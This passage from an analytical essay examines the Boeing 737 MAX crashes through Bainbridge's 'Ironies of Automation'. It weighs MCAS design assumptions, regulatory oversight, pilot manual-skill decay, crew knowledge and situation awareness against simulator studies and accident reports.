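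Pilots could still recover from a slow first response, however. The crew on the evening before recovered from a ten-second push, and so did the captain of Lion Air 610. The greater danger came when the pushes continued and a pilot trimmed only part of the way back. With a realistic response time, Boeing would have planned for a larger stabilizer movement, but it would still have missed the danger of repeated activations as long as it assumed that pilots would undo each one completely.

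### Fast failures and slower ones

A four-second deadline is sensible only if a person can be expected to meet it. Bainbridge sorted failures by how quickly they develop, from those that leave the operator several minutes to think to those that happen within seconds and without warning. The fastest failures need an automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process at all.

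Some failures fall between the two, and an operator can "buy time" in them with overlearned responses, actions practised so thoroughly that they take little thought. Bainbridge wrote that operators must practise these often on a realistic simulator, and that their trainers must understand the system well enough to be sure the training covers every category of failure. If the operator doesn't have time for every action needed, the machine must do some of them.

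MCAS fits best in this middle class. A single push lasted about ten seconds, but one push did not crash either aircraft. On Ethiopian 302, nearly four minutes passed between the first activation and the end of the recording. On Lion Air 610, the captain countered MCAS for several minutes before the first officer took control, and the first officer had less than a minute after it first activated under his control. The stick shaker also gave some warning, starting more than a minute before MCAS activated on the Ethiopian flight and about two minutes before on the Lion Air flight, but it indicated a stall, not a trim problem.

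Boeing had in effect also put the failure in Bainbridge's middle category, since the runaway stabilizer checklist is an overlearned response. But Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, which is closer to her fastest category. She wanted machines to handle those failures because people have no time to think.

Bainbridge's first condition was only partly met. The Joint Authorities team found that the training programme for pilots qualifying on the MAX included simulator exercises on a runaway stabilizer. The Ethiopian crew also needed to know that the trim wheel gets harder to turn as speed rises, and how to recognise and correct an aircraft that is already badly out of trim, but the programme did not specifically teach either.

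The second condition was not met at all. Boeing had not analysed what would happen if one false AOA reading triggered MCAS, so nobody could be sure that the practised response covered it. Pilots could still respond correctly, as the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed did, with some advantages that the crews of the two crashed flights lacked. But an occasional success does not satisfy Bainbridge's conditions, which concern when it is reasonable to rely on people.

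Bainbridge says that operators are left with the tasks designers can't work out how to automate. That explanation fits the MAX badly, because comparing sensors was a familiar technique and could have been used to check whether the two AOA vanes agreed. Boeing left the pilots to deal with a false reading because it believed they would cope, though it could have given much of that job to the software. Bainbridge's wider claim, that the leftover task may be one nobody has designed for a person, fits the MAX better.

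### The company and the regulator

The crashes may be explainable without a theory of automation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed them on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists the pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, which led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

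Some of the details are hard to explain as honest error. The FAA lets certain Boeing employees make certification decisions on its behalf. According to the House report, as quoted by AirInsight, one of them agreed in 2013 that Boeing should not emphasise MCAS as a "new function". Boeing feared that emphasising it would raise costs and bring "a greater certification and training impact". Four such employees knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

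The Joint Authorities Technical Review found weaknesses on the FAA's side as well. The office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA at first kept control of the safety documents related to MCAS but later handed that control to Boeing. There were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

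In Bainbridge's defence, designer error is the first irony in her paper, and this error concerned her own subject, what a person can do when automation goes wrong. Misconduct does not fully explain the error either. The four assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for every model. An honest manufacturer could have followed the same guidance and given a similar system the same rating. Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, his Senate testimony as chairman of the NTSB, warned that the process behind the original assessment was still in use for new designs.

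But this defence is weak support for Bainbridge's theory of automation, because designers' mistakes contribute to accidents in all kinds of machines, automated or not. Boeing's engineers also made nearly the opposite mistake to the designers she had in mind, who distrust the operator. The engineers relied on pilots to react promptly and dependably enough to make up for protection left out of the software.

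Bainbridge's theory explains what such an error does to the operator better than it explains why people make it. It does not explain why the 2012 test result did not change the four-second assumption, or why Boeing kept that result from the FAA. Money and schedules are a more plausible explanation for both.

Commercial pressures are a less plausible explanation for the guidance itself. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, which found that the existing ways of assessing human error in a design were not "very satisfactory" and called for better methods of predicting how people respond to failures. The FAA still did not require such methods when it certified the MAX 8 in 2017. Competition with the A320neo can't explain the FAA's delay in the years before the MAX programme began, and Bainbridge's paper does little to explain why regulators leave a known weakness alone.

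## Manual skill and its decay

Disuse can explain the crashes only if airline pilots lose manual skill when they don't use it and that loss showed in how these two crews flew. The evidence that pilots lose skill is fairly good, but the evidence from the crashes is much weaker.

According to Bainbridge, an operator who doesn't practise loses his feel for how far to move a control to correct a given error, which engineers call the gain, and for when to move it. A practised operator can settle the process with one correction, but one who has lost this feel has to move the control, wait to see the effect, and then adjust. Waiting makes his corrections late, so they overshoot and the process swings back and forth around its target. This takes attention, so his workload rises during a take-over, just when he needs spare attention to find the fault.

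Pilots who have flown little by hand lately should therefore hold their path less accurately, and work the controls harder while doing it.

### How much airline pilots lose

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 pilots in flight simulators. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the same flights and describes the set-up in detail. One European airline's rostering department picked the pilots at random. In the simulation, they were approaching Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet, when the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. The flight director is a display that works out which way the pilot should steer. Without it or the autopilot, the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand, using only their basic instruments.

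| Group | Pilots | Average total flight hours | Landings flown in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The long-haul pilots strayed further from the beams. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flight hours or years since flight school, so an experienced long-haul captain could be less accurate than a first officer with a quarter of his hours.

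Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. Many of these pilots were probably among the 126. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits for a licence test. Both groups had four simulator sessions a year, so the researchers attributed the difference to everyday flying.

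The experiment doesn't show directly that anyone's skill decayed, because it compared different pilots at a single point in time. The aircraft may also account for some of the difference between the groups. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike.

The stick movements partly match the mechanism Bainbridge described. In an early analysis of the data, long-haul captains moved the stick more than short-haul first officers did, and more often in two directions at once. Haslbeck and colleagues found that pilots who mostly moved the stick in one direction at a time stayed closer to the ideal path.

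The flight paths match Bainbridge's account less well. She would expect the less practised pilots to swing around the target, but on the vertical beam the short-haul pilots did so more often than the less practised long-haul pilots, in 78 per cent of cases against 57 per cent, because they kept correcting small errors. In this task, the long-haul pilots were more likely to leave an error in place and fly steadily a little too high or too low.

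*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) was more reassuring about hand-flying, concluding that the pilots it tested were rusty but mostly competent. The study put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 hours, in a NASA simulator. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, pilots missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 4 of 48 cases on autopilot, 11 of 48 when steering by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 when steering by hand without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, and recent practice made no significant difference either.

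These results can be reconciled. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so they would have missed most of the small deviations that Haslbeck and Hoermann measured. Their sample of 16 pilots could also reveal only large effects, and the pilots had volunteered, which probably skewed the sample towards good ones. Most likely, experienced pilots lose some precision through lack of practice, but rarely enough to endanger an aircraft.

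### The thinking that goes with hand-flying

The same 16 pilots did much worse at the mental tasks of flying than at handling the controls. When Casner and colleagues had them navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route, only one finished without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. None of the 16 said they practised this kind of navigation.

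The researchers also secretly turned off the system that announces instrument failures, then blocked the aircraft's air-pressure sensors so that every airspeed display was wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false speed until the stick shaker went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, and only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the stick shaker no more than twice before they solved the problem, while the other half set it off between 4 and 13 times.

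Pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest, so the problem looks more like a hard task than a decayed skill. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others.

Better evidence of decay comes from a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated. Here the same people did get worse, but they had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots go on working with the autopilot engaged.

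Both findings about hand-eye skill depend on the pilots having learned it well to begin with. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for pilots whose early training puts less weight on it. In *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, her 2019 testimony to Congress for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Endsley says that pilots trained mainly to operate through automation may never form solid manual skills. Poor manual flying by such pilots would not necessarily mean that their skills had decayed.

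In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence. Anyone who held that licence must once have met the standard, which suggests that those pilots had lost some skill. Haslbeck and colleagues add that Gillen's pilots rated their own skills higher than their simulator performance justified, so pilots may not notice the loss.

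*Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), published by Halldale in the training trade press, reports that one large airline analysed its data and found that 30 per cent of pilots used excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This is close to the oscillation Bainbridge predicted. The percentage alone does not establish whether those pilots used to fly better, or whether pilots who practise more avoid the problem. Halldale also reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the airline's flight data monitoring. If so, the monitoring may be discouraging the practice that would improve their flying.

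### Two pilots on the same aircraft

The strongest argument that decayed manual skill contributed to the crashes comes from the last minute of Lion Air 610, after the captain handed control to the first officer.

The thumb switches move the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS does, so undoing the first MCAS push after the handover would have taken around ten seconds of nose-up trim. The first officer's corrections totaled about ten seconds over the whole minute, while MCAS pushed the nose down at least four times. A pilot who had lost his feel for the size and timing of a correction might trim this way, pressing briefly, waiting to see what happened and pressing again.

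The first officer may have trimmed too little for reasons other than decayed skill. The aircraft felt normal when he took over, and Barshi and colleagues think he may not have known that the captain had been trimming. They also see signs of severe stress. When the captain first asked him to take control, before MCAS had activated, the first officer told him to stand by and suggested raising the flaps. Stress could make a pilot trim too little even if he had recently practiced flying by hand.

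His errors also don't look much like the oscillation Bainbridge describes, since they were all in the same direction. They are a little more like the long-haul pilots' habit of leaving an error in place, but the comparison is loose because those pilots were tolerating a small deviation on a display, while he was pulling on the column with more than 80 pounds of force.

The main evidence against a general loss of manual skill is that the captain kept the aircraft in trim through more than 20 pushes. Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully conscious of doing it. If they are right, this was the kind of deeply learned hand-eye skill that Casner and colleagues found to last. His trimming kept the aircraft flying but did not help identify the fault, and it may have made the fault seem less urgent than it was.

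One pilot's success weakens the idea that flying the MAX under MCAS required manual skill that airline pilots had generally lost, though it doesn't rule out that another pilot's skill had decayed.

### Trim and thrust on Ethiopian 302

BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, took part in the Ethiopian investigation and criticized the crew's handling. By its figures, the captain was pulling with 100 to 125 pounds of force when he made his two-second trim correction, and his second, longer correction did not make up for MCAS's first nose-down trim.

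Crews who tried the same situation in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming until they had relieved the force on the column. This seems to count against the captain, although the crews presumably knew what they were there to study. They also said that pilots don't often need to trim that much in normal flight. If they are right, a pilot could fly by hand every week and still get little practice at long trim corrections.

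Thrust control is harder to treat as a manual skill, because pulling the thrust levers back takes no delicate sense of gain or timing. BEA thought that leaving the engines near take-off power made the aircraft much harder to control because of the speed it gained. Leaving the levers forward more likely reflects a lapse of attention to speed or a forgotten procedure than a decline in manual skill.

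The procedure for a stall warning begins with memory items, which include disengaging the autopilot and the automatic throttle. The crew left the automatic throttle on, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. He tried once at about 350 feet, below the airline's 500-foot minimum, which BEA took as a possible sign of mounting stress. If the crew forgot the memory items, that would fit the finding that memory of procedures fades faster than hand-eye skill. But the Ethiopian investigators, quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, noted that Boeing's recommended training did not cover a stall during departure. Pilots usually practised stall recovery with the automatic throttle already off. On that account, the crew had never learned to disengage it in this situation.

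BEA also found very little coordination between the pilots. After a failed attempt to engage the autopilot, the captain asked "What's going on?" and got no answer. BEA thought the stick shaker had overwhelmed the first officer, possibly because he lacked experience. He had only 361 flight hours in total, so he had barely had time to form manual flying skills and can hardly have lost them through years of automated flying.

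### When strength runs out

For part of the Ethiopian flight, skill may have mattered less than strength. Federal rules limit how hard a pilot should have to pull to control pitch. The short-term limit is 50 or 75 pounds, depending on whether the pilot is using one hand or two, and the long-term limit is 10 pounds. Endsley cites an FAA study of what people can actually manage:

- More than 60 per cent of women, and between 15 and 65 per cent of men depending on age, could not meet the short-term requirement.
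- Between 42 and 60 per cent of women, and 12 per cent of men, could not hold even 10 pounds for five minutes.

The Ethiopian pilots had to pull far harder than that for two and a half minutes, and Endsley presumes that they turned the electric trim back on because they could no longer hold the nose up. Hand-flying practice does not prepare a pilot for pulling that hard for that long, and many qualified pilots would probably have tired sooner.

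The crew's strength can't explain the whole accident, because the load on the column came from a stabilizer that was out of position. Until the crew moved the cutout switches, the captain could have relieved that load with the electric trim switch under his thumb. After that they had only the manual trim wheel, which the speed had made so stiff that turning it was perhaps physically impossible. BEA attributed the unmanageable forces on both the column and the wheel to the combination of insufficient trim and excessive speed.

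This doesn't apply to the Lion Air first officer. His thumb switches worked until the end, so the force on his column resulted from his short corrections and can't explain why he made them.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian final report of December 2022 gave the accident's probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. The contributing factors concerned the design of MCAS and Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

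The BEA wanted the report to include the crew's inadequate actions and poor coordination, especially before MCAS first activated. It also criticised how Ethiopian Airlines had passed on the warning issued after the Lion Air crash. Pilots had received the warning through Logipad, a tablet system that gave the airline no way to check that they had read and understood it.

The NTSB went further, arguing in comments quoted by Aviation Week that the crew could have recovered the aircraft, even with MCAS pushing the nose down, by following procedures that existed at the time. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself because the Ethiopian investigators had left them out of their report. According to Aviation Week, the report linked to the comments online but did not print them.

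Part of the dispute is about whether the warnings of disagreeing airspeed and altitude appeared in the cockpit. If they didn't, the pilots can't be faulted for ignoring them. The flight recorder doesn't capture these messages. The Ethiopian investigators thought the warnings never appeared. BEA and the NTSB thought they did, based on calculations and simulator tests, and BEA concluded that the crew most probably didn't see them.

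The dispute over the cockpit voice recording was worse. BEA complained that the published extracts left out passages showing the first officer's difficulties. The NTSB said that the Ethiopians had changed the agreed transcript without consulting the other investigators. Such omissions make the Ethiopian defence of the crew harder to trust. Neither side was fully impartial, since Ethiopia was judging its own airline and the NTSB is an agency of the country that built and certified the aircraft.

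The NTSB and the Ethiopian investigators were partly answering different questions about the crew's behaviour. The NTSB asked whether the right actions would have saved the aircraft. The Ethiopians asked why the pilots didn't take them, and answered that the stick shaker and a rush of inconsistent warnings can destroy a crew's understanding of what is happening. Both could be right, because a procedure can work even if many crews would fail to carry it out under those conditions. The NTSB itself said that a design must allow for how people can be expected to behave.

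A similar argument had taken place in public in 2019, when the journalist William Langewiesche blamed the crashes on poor airmanship and the retired airline captain Chesley Sullenberger replied to him.

None of this shows whether the pilots' skills had decayed from disuse. "Poor airmanship" describes how a pilot flew, not whether he had ever flown better. BEA's criticisms of the training, the crew's experience and how the airline taught its pilots would all apply equally if the crew had never acquired the skills.

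### What would show that skill had decayed

Total flight hours, such as the Lion Air pilots' 6,000 and 5,200, are a poor guide to manual skill. In *Flying the Needles*, recent practice predicted it better. The important figure is how much each pilot had flown by hand in the previous few months. Airlines could get this from routine flight data by checking how soon after take-off pilots engaged the autopilot, how long before landing they disengaged it, and how often they made long trim corrections.

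Manual skill may have decayed less in these crews than in long-haul ones. The 737 mostly flies short and medium routes, so its pilots take off and land often, and short-haul pilots flew more accurately than long-haul pilots in the Munich tests. But even pilots who land often may do little hand-flying if they use the autopilot for all but the first and last minutes of each flight.

Training records could show whether a pilot lost a skill or never developed it. If he trimmed well in his early simulator checks and badly in recent ones, he had probably lost the skill. If he had been weak from the start, disuse did not cause the weakness, though automation may still have hidden it, as in Strauch's example of the turboprop captain.

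A simulator experiment could test whether practice would have helped. Researchers would give the same failure, with all its warnings, to pilots who hand-fly often and to similar pilots who rarely do. If only the practised group trimmed fully, the disuse thesis would be considerably stronger. If both groups failed, the task itself would be the problem. Endsley mentions an experiment on another automation accident in which 10 of 12 pilots repeated the original crew's error, but it did not compare pilots by how much they practised.

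The simulator would also need realistic forces on the column and the trim wheel. Otherwise pilots might succeed at something they couldn't do in the aircraft. The Joint Authorities team found that the trim wheel in one of Boeing's simulators lacked realistic forces.

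## Knowledge the pilots lacked

Bainbridge thought that knowledge, like manual skill, depends on regular use. An operator who meets an unusual fault has to work out a new way to handle it, which requires knowing how the process behaves. People recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it only by using it and seeing what happens.

Bainbridge doubted the value of classroom teaching without practical exercises. People taught this way probably won't understand much of the theory, because they have no framework to fit it into. They won't remember much either, because they have never had to recall it in the middle of the task.

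### What the crews knew about MCAS

The Lion Air pilots had never learned about MCAS. KNKT found nothing about it in their manuals or training. Boeing regarded an MCAS fault as similar to trim faults on earlier 737s and did not expect crews to encounter the system in normal operation. *The Skill Assumption* (van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) reports that both crews trained for the switch to the MAX only on a tablet.

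The mechanism Bainbridge described, in which people forget what they once knew or fail to absorb what they are taught, does not cover knowledge that pilots were never given. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) describes an earlier case, in which an MD-81's engines took in ice during take-off from Sweden in 1991. The damaged engines began to surge, and an automatic system increased their power without the pilots' knowledge. This worsened the surging and contributed to the failure of both engines. Neither the pilots nor the airline had known that the system existed.

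The Lion Air crew also had false information. Boeing's description of the MAX included a message that would appear when the two AOA vanes disagreed, but Boeing had not enabled the message correctly, so it did not work on this aircraft. A pilot who knew the description could reasonably have concluded from the missing message that the vanes were working properly.

KNKT believed that knowing about MCAS would have improved the crew's chances. The previous evening's crew knew no more about it and still landed safely, so the knowledge was not essential. But it would have given the accident crew another option, because a pilot who knew that MCAS could not act with the flaps out would have had a good reason to leave them out. The stick shaker would still have continued, and Barshi and colleagues think the crew's confusion began before MCAS activated.

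After the first crash, Boeing issued a bulletin for pilots and messages to airlines, and the FAA issued an emergency directive, but accounts differ on how much of this reached the two Ethiopian pilots. Endsley told Congress that the pilots in both accidents had no previous knowledge of MCAS. Barshi and colleagues write that the Ethiopian crew "supposedly knew" about it and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. The word "supposedly" is fair because the airline had no way to check that its pilots had read the warning.

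The Ethiopian Airlines first officer had probably taken in at least part of the written notice, since he soon proposed using the cutout switches, which the Lion Air pilots never used. The flights differed in many other ways, but this is some evidence that such notices can help.

The Ethiopian crew seem to have lacked the knowledge surrounding that instruction, such as why they should trim before cutting the power and why they should keep the speed down. This is close to what Bainbridge wrote about classroom instruction, because someone can remember a step without understanding what it will do. Endsley similarly argues that pilots need experience detecting and handling a failure as well as a written description of it.

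The evidence is not conclusive, because the pilots may have understood all this and been too overloaded to act on it. They may have restored electric power because they misjudged what MCAS would do next, or as a deliberate last resort when they could no longer hold the nose up.

### A better case for forgetting

Bainbridge's premise fits the pilots' knowledge of unreliable airspeed better than it fits their knowledge of MCAS. A pilot who can't trust the airspeed display can set a nose attitude and engine thrust that he knows will give a safe speed. The training manual for Lion Air's 737 pilots, which KNKT reproduces, warns that reliance on automation has "de-emphasized" this practice. It recommends that pilots occasionally note the usual settings during normal flight.

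These settings are memory items, but when the captain of Lion Air 610 asked for them, he got no response. KNKT concluded that the first officer was not familiar with the checklist. His training records showed that he had trouble identifying the right checklist, so he may never have learned this one well, rather than having forgotten it.

The memorised settings might have helped considerably on Ethiopian 302. According to the manual, the flaps-up settings keep the aircraft below its overspeed limit, and the trim wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. Nothing shows whether the pilots had forgotten the settings or never realised they needed them.

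### Knowing the checklist but missing the cue

Van Paassen and colleagues think that the second possibility, failing to recognise the moment to act, explains the pilots' trouble with the runaway stabilizer procedure. They assume that both crews knew the steps and ask why the situation did not prompt them. Their argument relies on Jens Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour:

- **Skill.** People act through practised movement with little conscious thought, as when a pilot holds the aircraft steady by hand. They respond to what Rasmussen called signals, such as the changing position of a needle.
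- **Rule.** People recognise a familiar situation and do what they have learned to do in it. The recognised situation is a sign. The rule need not be a written one, and many are simply habits.
- **Knowledge.** People reason about a situation for which they have no ready response, using symbols, meaning ideas about how the world works. This is slow and laborious, and mistakes are common.

Van Paassen illustrates the middle level with his dishwasher. He opened it to put in dirty dishes, felt warm, humid air, and emptied it instead. He had felt that air many times before, so he didn't need to reason about whether the cycle had finished.

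A memory item should work in the same way, with the pilot recognising the problem and carrying out the steps. But in Rasmussen's scheme the recognition happens at the level of skill, so pilots have to learn it through experience. Memorising the steps doesn't teach them what the problem looks, sounds and feels like.

The runaway stabilizer checklist applies when "uncommanded stabilizer trim movement occurs continuously". This described the fault well on older aircraft, where the usual cause was a switch or electrical part that stuck after the pilot had trimmed. MCAS, however, moved the stabilizer intermittently.

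| | Older runaway | MCAS on the accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Usually after the pilot trims | Without a trim command from the pilot |
| Movement | Steady, and does not stop | Separate bursts |
| Direction | Continues the way the pilot trimmed | Opposes the pilot's corrections |
| Other warnings | Usually none | Stick shaker, disagreeing instruments and others |

Van Paassen and colleagues argue that the checklist's condition was not strictly met. They also point out that speed trim, an ordinary 737 system, moves the stabilizer for several seconds at a time while the pilot is flying by hand. One of them, a KLM pilot, had found that it sometimes trimmed in the opposite direction from the one he expected when he changed speed. 737 pilots therefore often see the trim wheel turn by itself and do nothing about it. Bainbridge wanted operators to learn from use and feedback,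 but everyday use of the 737 probably taught pilots to ignore the movement of the trim wheel, which was the cue they needed.

For contrast, the paper describes the pilots of a small Swearingen Metro research aircraft whose trim often ran away in the older way. They recognised the problem instantly, pulled the circuit breaker, worked the trim switches to free them, and pushed the breaker back in.

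Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the failure, but van Paassen and colleagues think this recognition was missing. Their explanation fits Lion Air 610 well, since the captain repeatedly corrected the trim without treating the problem as a runaway. Without a familiar pattern, the crew had to reason their way to the cause. Burian and colleagues explain that this is hard in an emergency because stress narrows attention and reduces how much a person can hold in mind. Stress does much less harm to well-learned movements, so a pilot might trim well for minutes without working out why he had to.

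The explanation fits Ethiopian 302 less well. Van Paassen and colleagues say that pilots can learn to recognise the trigger only by practising in a simulator under realistic conditions. Yet the Ethiopian crew reached for the cutout switches quickly, apparently with only a written warning and whatever refresher they had received. Practice may well make recognition faster and more dependable, but the claim that it is necessary is too strong, and the paper doesn't report an experiment that could settle the question.

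The crew that landed safely the evening before also had no practised pattern. Van Paassen and colleagues credit the third pilot, who was not flying and so had time to see that the trim was the greatest threat. KNKT gives more credit to the captain, who knew about the sensor replacement and asked the third pilot to help with cockpit tasks. On either account, slow reasoning can work when a crew has more people and better information.

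### An aircraft that pilots could not predict

Boeing's change to the floor switch, which let MCAS keep trimming while the pilot pulled back, also made the aircraft harder to understand. Barshi and colleagues compared the trim logic of the MAX and the previous 737 by diagramming each as a set of states, such as "motor engaged" and "motor disengaged", and the events that switch between them.

The cockpit had no indication of which system was trimming, so a pilot could not tell beforehand whether pulling back on the column would stop the trim motor. Barshi and colleagues describe the aircraft as non-deterministic from the pilot's point of view, even though a designer who knew the full logic could predict its behavior exactly. They identify asymmetry as a separate problem, because moving the column always stopped nose-up trim but only sometimes stopped nose-down trim. A display showing when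 MCAS was active would not have removed that inconsistency.

Their analysis adds outdated knowledge to Bainbridge's concerns about knowledge that operators forget or never properly acquire. A pilot coming from the older 737 could remember correctly how the control column affected trim on that model, but Boeing had changed this on the MAX. More practice on the older model would only have strengthened the mistaken expectation.

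It is less clear how much this mattered in the crashes. Barshi and colleagues inferred pilots' expectations from the logic of the older aircraft, without testing any pilots. Trim runaways are rare, so few pilots can have experienced the column stopping one. The thumb switches stopped MCAS every time, and the Lion Air captain used them throughout. The Ethiopian captain pulled hard and trimmed briefly, which might mean he expected the column to stop the motor. But he would have had to pull anyway to hold the nose up.

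### Automation surprise and mode error

Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for something automation does that its user did not expect and cannot explain. When highly automated cockpits first came into airline service, Earl Wiener found that pilots kept wanting to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got there, and what it would do next.

In a mode error, a person can't tell which mode a system is in and so misjudges how it will respond. Barshi and colleagues put the column problem in this category because pulling back stops the trim when one system is trimming but not when another is. The term doesn't quite fit the Lion Air crew, who didn't know the second system existed.

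Endsley writes that pilots are most likely to be confused by automation when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction from them, when they have gaps in their knowledge of how it works, and when it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions applied on Lion Air 610. The pilots of Ethiopian 302 probably had a smaller gap in their knowledge, but the other two conditions were the same.

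Automation surprise explains Lion Air 610 better than the disuse thesis does. It doesn't require the pilots to have lost any skill, and it applies as easily to pilots flying by hand as to those watching an autopilot. It is less useful for Ethiopian 302, where the crew soon identified the trim as a problem and had the greatest difficulty after switching it off. It also doesn't explain why the previous evening's Lion Air crew, who were presumably just as surprised, landed safely.

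Neither concept explains why Boeing left pilots in this position, whereas the leftover-task thesis at least offers a possible explanation. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) examines "literal-minded" automation, which acts correctly for the situation in its model of the world when the real situation is different. MCAS fits this description well, because pushing the nose down was the right response to the angle of attack it received, but that angle was false. This accounts for the surprise, while Bainbridge's argument is more useful for asking who had to deal with it.

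### Where the 7 per cent comes from

In her testimony, Endsley cites a NASA study as finding that pilots had a 7 per cent probability of responding correctly to emergencies for which they had not trained, compared with 86 per cent for highly trained "textbook" emergencies. If the lower figure applied to the MAX, the crews would have been very likely to fail.

The study, a 2005 paper by Burian and colleagues, takes its numbers from an earlier review by Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*. Burian and Barshi searched a database of voluntary safety reports from people in aviation and found slightly more than 250 from January 1999 to July 2000. A team of researchers and airline pilots judged 107 of them relevant and sorted them as follows.

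| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Other | 6 | 79 | 85 |

Nineteen out of 22 is 86 per cent, and 6 out of 85 is 7 per cent. These percentages describe a set of reports and can't be read as the probability that a pilot will respond correctly. Nobody verified the reports, and Burian and Barshi warn that a voluntary system can't show how often such events occur. A pilot who deals smoothly with an unfamiliar fault may also have less reason to report it.

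Besides pilots' mistakes, "not handled well" also covered problems with the checklists and other materials, and with what other people did. In one report, a crew who lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing tried to use a checklist designed only for flight, and the aircraft ran off the taxiway. In another, a controller made an aircraft with a declared emergency fly a full circle to keep it clear of other traffic.

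The two classifications also overlap. An emergency counted as textbook partly because it had a well-written checklist, and well-written procedures were one sign of good handling. Some of the gap between 7 and 86 per cent therefore comes from the definitions.

The reports still give some support to the idea that crews have more trouble in situations they haven't practised. They can't be used to estimate how likely the MAX crews were to have trouble, because their emergency was only partly familiar. Pilots trained for a runaway stabilizer and had a checklist for it, but this runaway came in an unfamiliar form and with several other warnings.

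### Instructions and intelligence

Bainbridge argued that written procedures can't cover every possibility, so operators have to notice where a procedure doesn't fit and fill in the gaps. She thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

Burian and colleagues describe airline training similarly. To save simulator time, instructors often present one malfunction after another and reset the simulator before the crew has handled any of them through to landing. Crews rarely practice handling a problem that has no checklist, or one where the checklist doesn't work.

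Both MAX crews needed to do more than follow a procedure. Lion Air's training manual required pilots to positively identify the system at fault before beginning a checklist, which left the hardest part of the problem to them. The Ethiopian crew found the right checklist but had to work out for themselves that they should trim first.

Following instructions can itself require thinking. In 1988 an older 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or much of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before they landed, mostly from memory. One of them told the researchers that she had time to consult the printed emergency checklists only twice. No procedure could have covered how to combine 17 checklists, and the crew could hardly have done it without already knowing most of the steps by heart.

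## Awareness of what the automation is doing

A pilot can have the right skills and know the right checklist, and still not know what the aircraft is doing. In Bainbridge's account, quick decisions depend on a current picture of the process, which people build up by controlling it. She also holds that nobody can keep watching for rare events for long. An operator who sits in front of an automatic system can therefore lose track of it, and then have to take over without knowing what state it is in.

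The pilots of the two MAX flights seem to have at least partly lost track of what their aircraft were doing. But they had little chance to lose track in the way these premises describe.

### How a current picture builds up

Bainbridge distinguishes working storage from the short-term memory that holds a telephone number. Working storage holds the results of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, including what he means to do next, rather than raw readings. For example, a pilot about to level off knows that he has 200 feet to go, that he has begun to reduce thrust, and that the speed should soon settle. Someone glancing at the same dials would see the readings but wouldn't know what the pilot plans to do.

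Operators who only watch the automation make few predictions and no decisions, so they have little knowledge of what the process is currently doing to draw on. If they have to act quickly, they act on minimal information. They can use wider knowledge of the process only after they have had time to check and think.

Later researchers study much the same thing under the name situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the tendency of people who have been watching automation to detect problems poorly and take over slowly.

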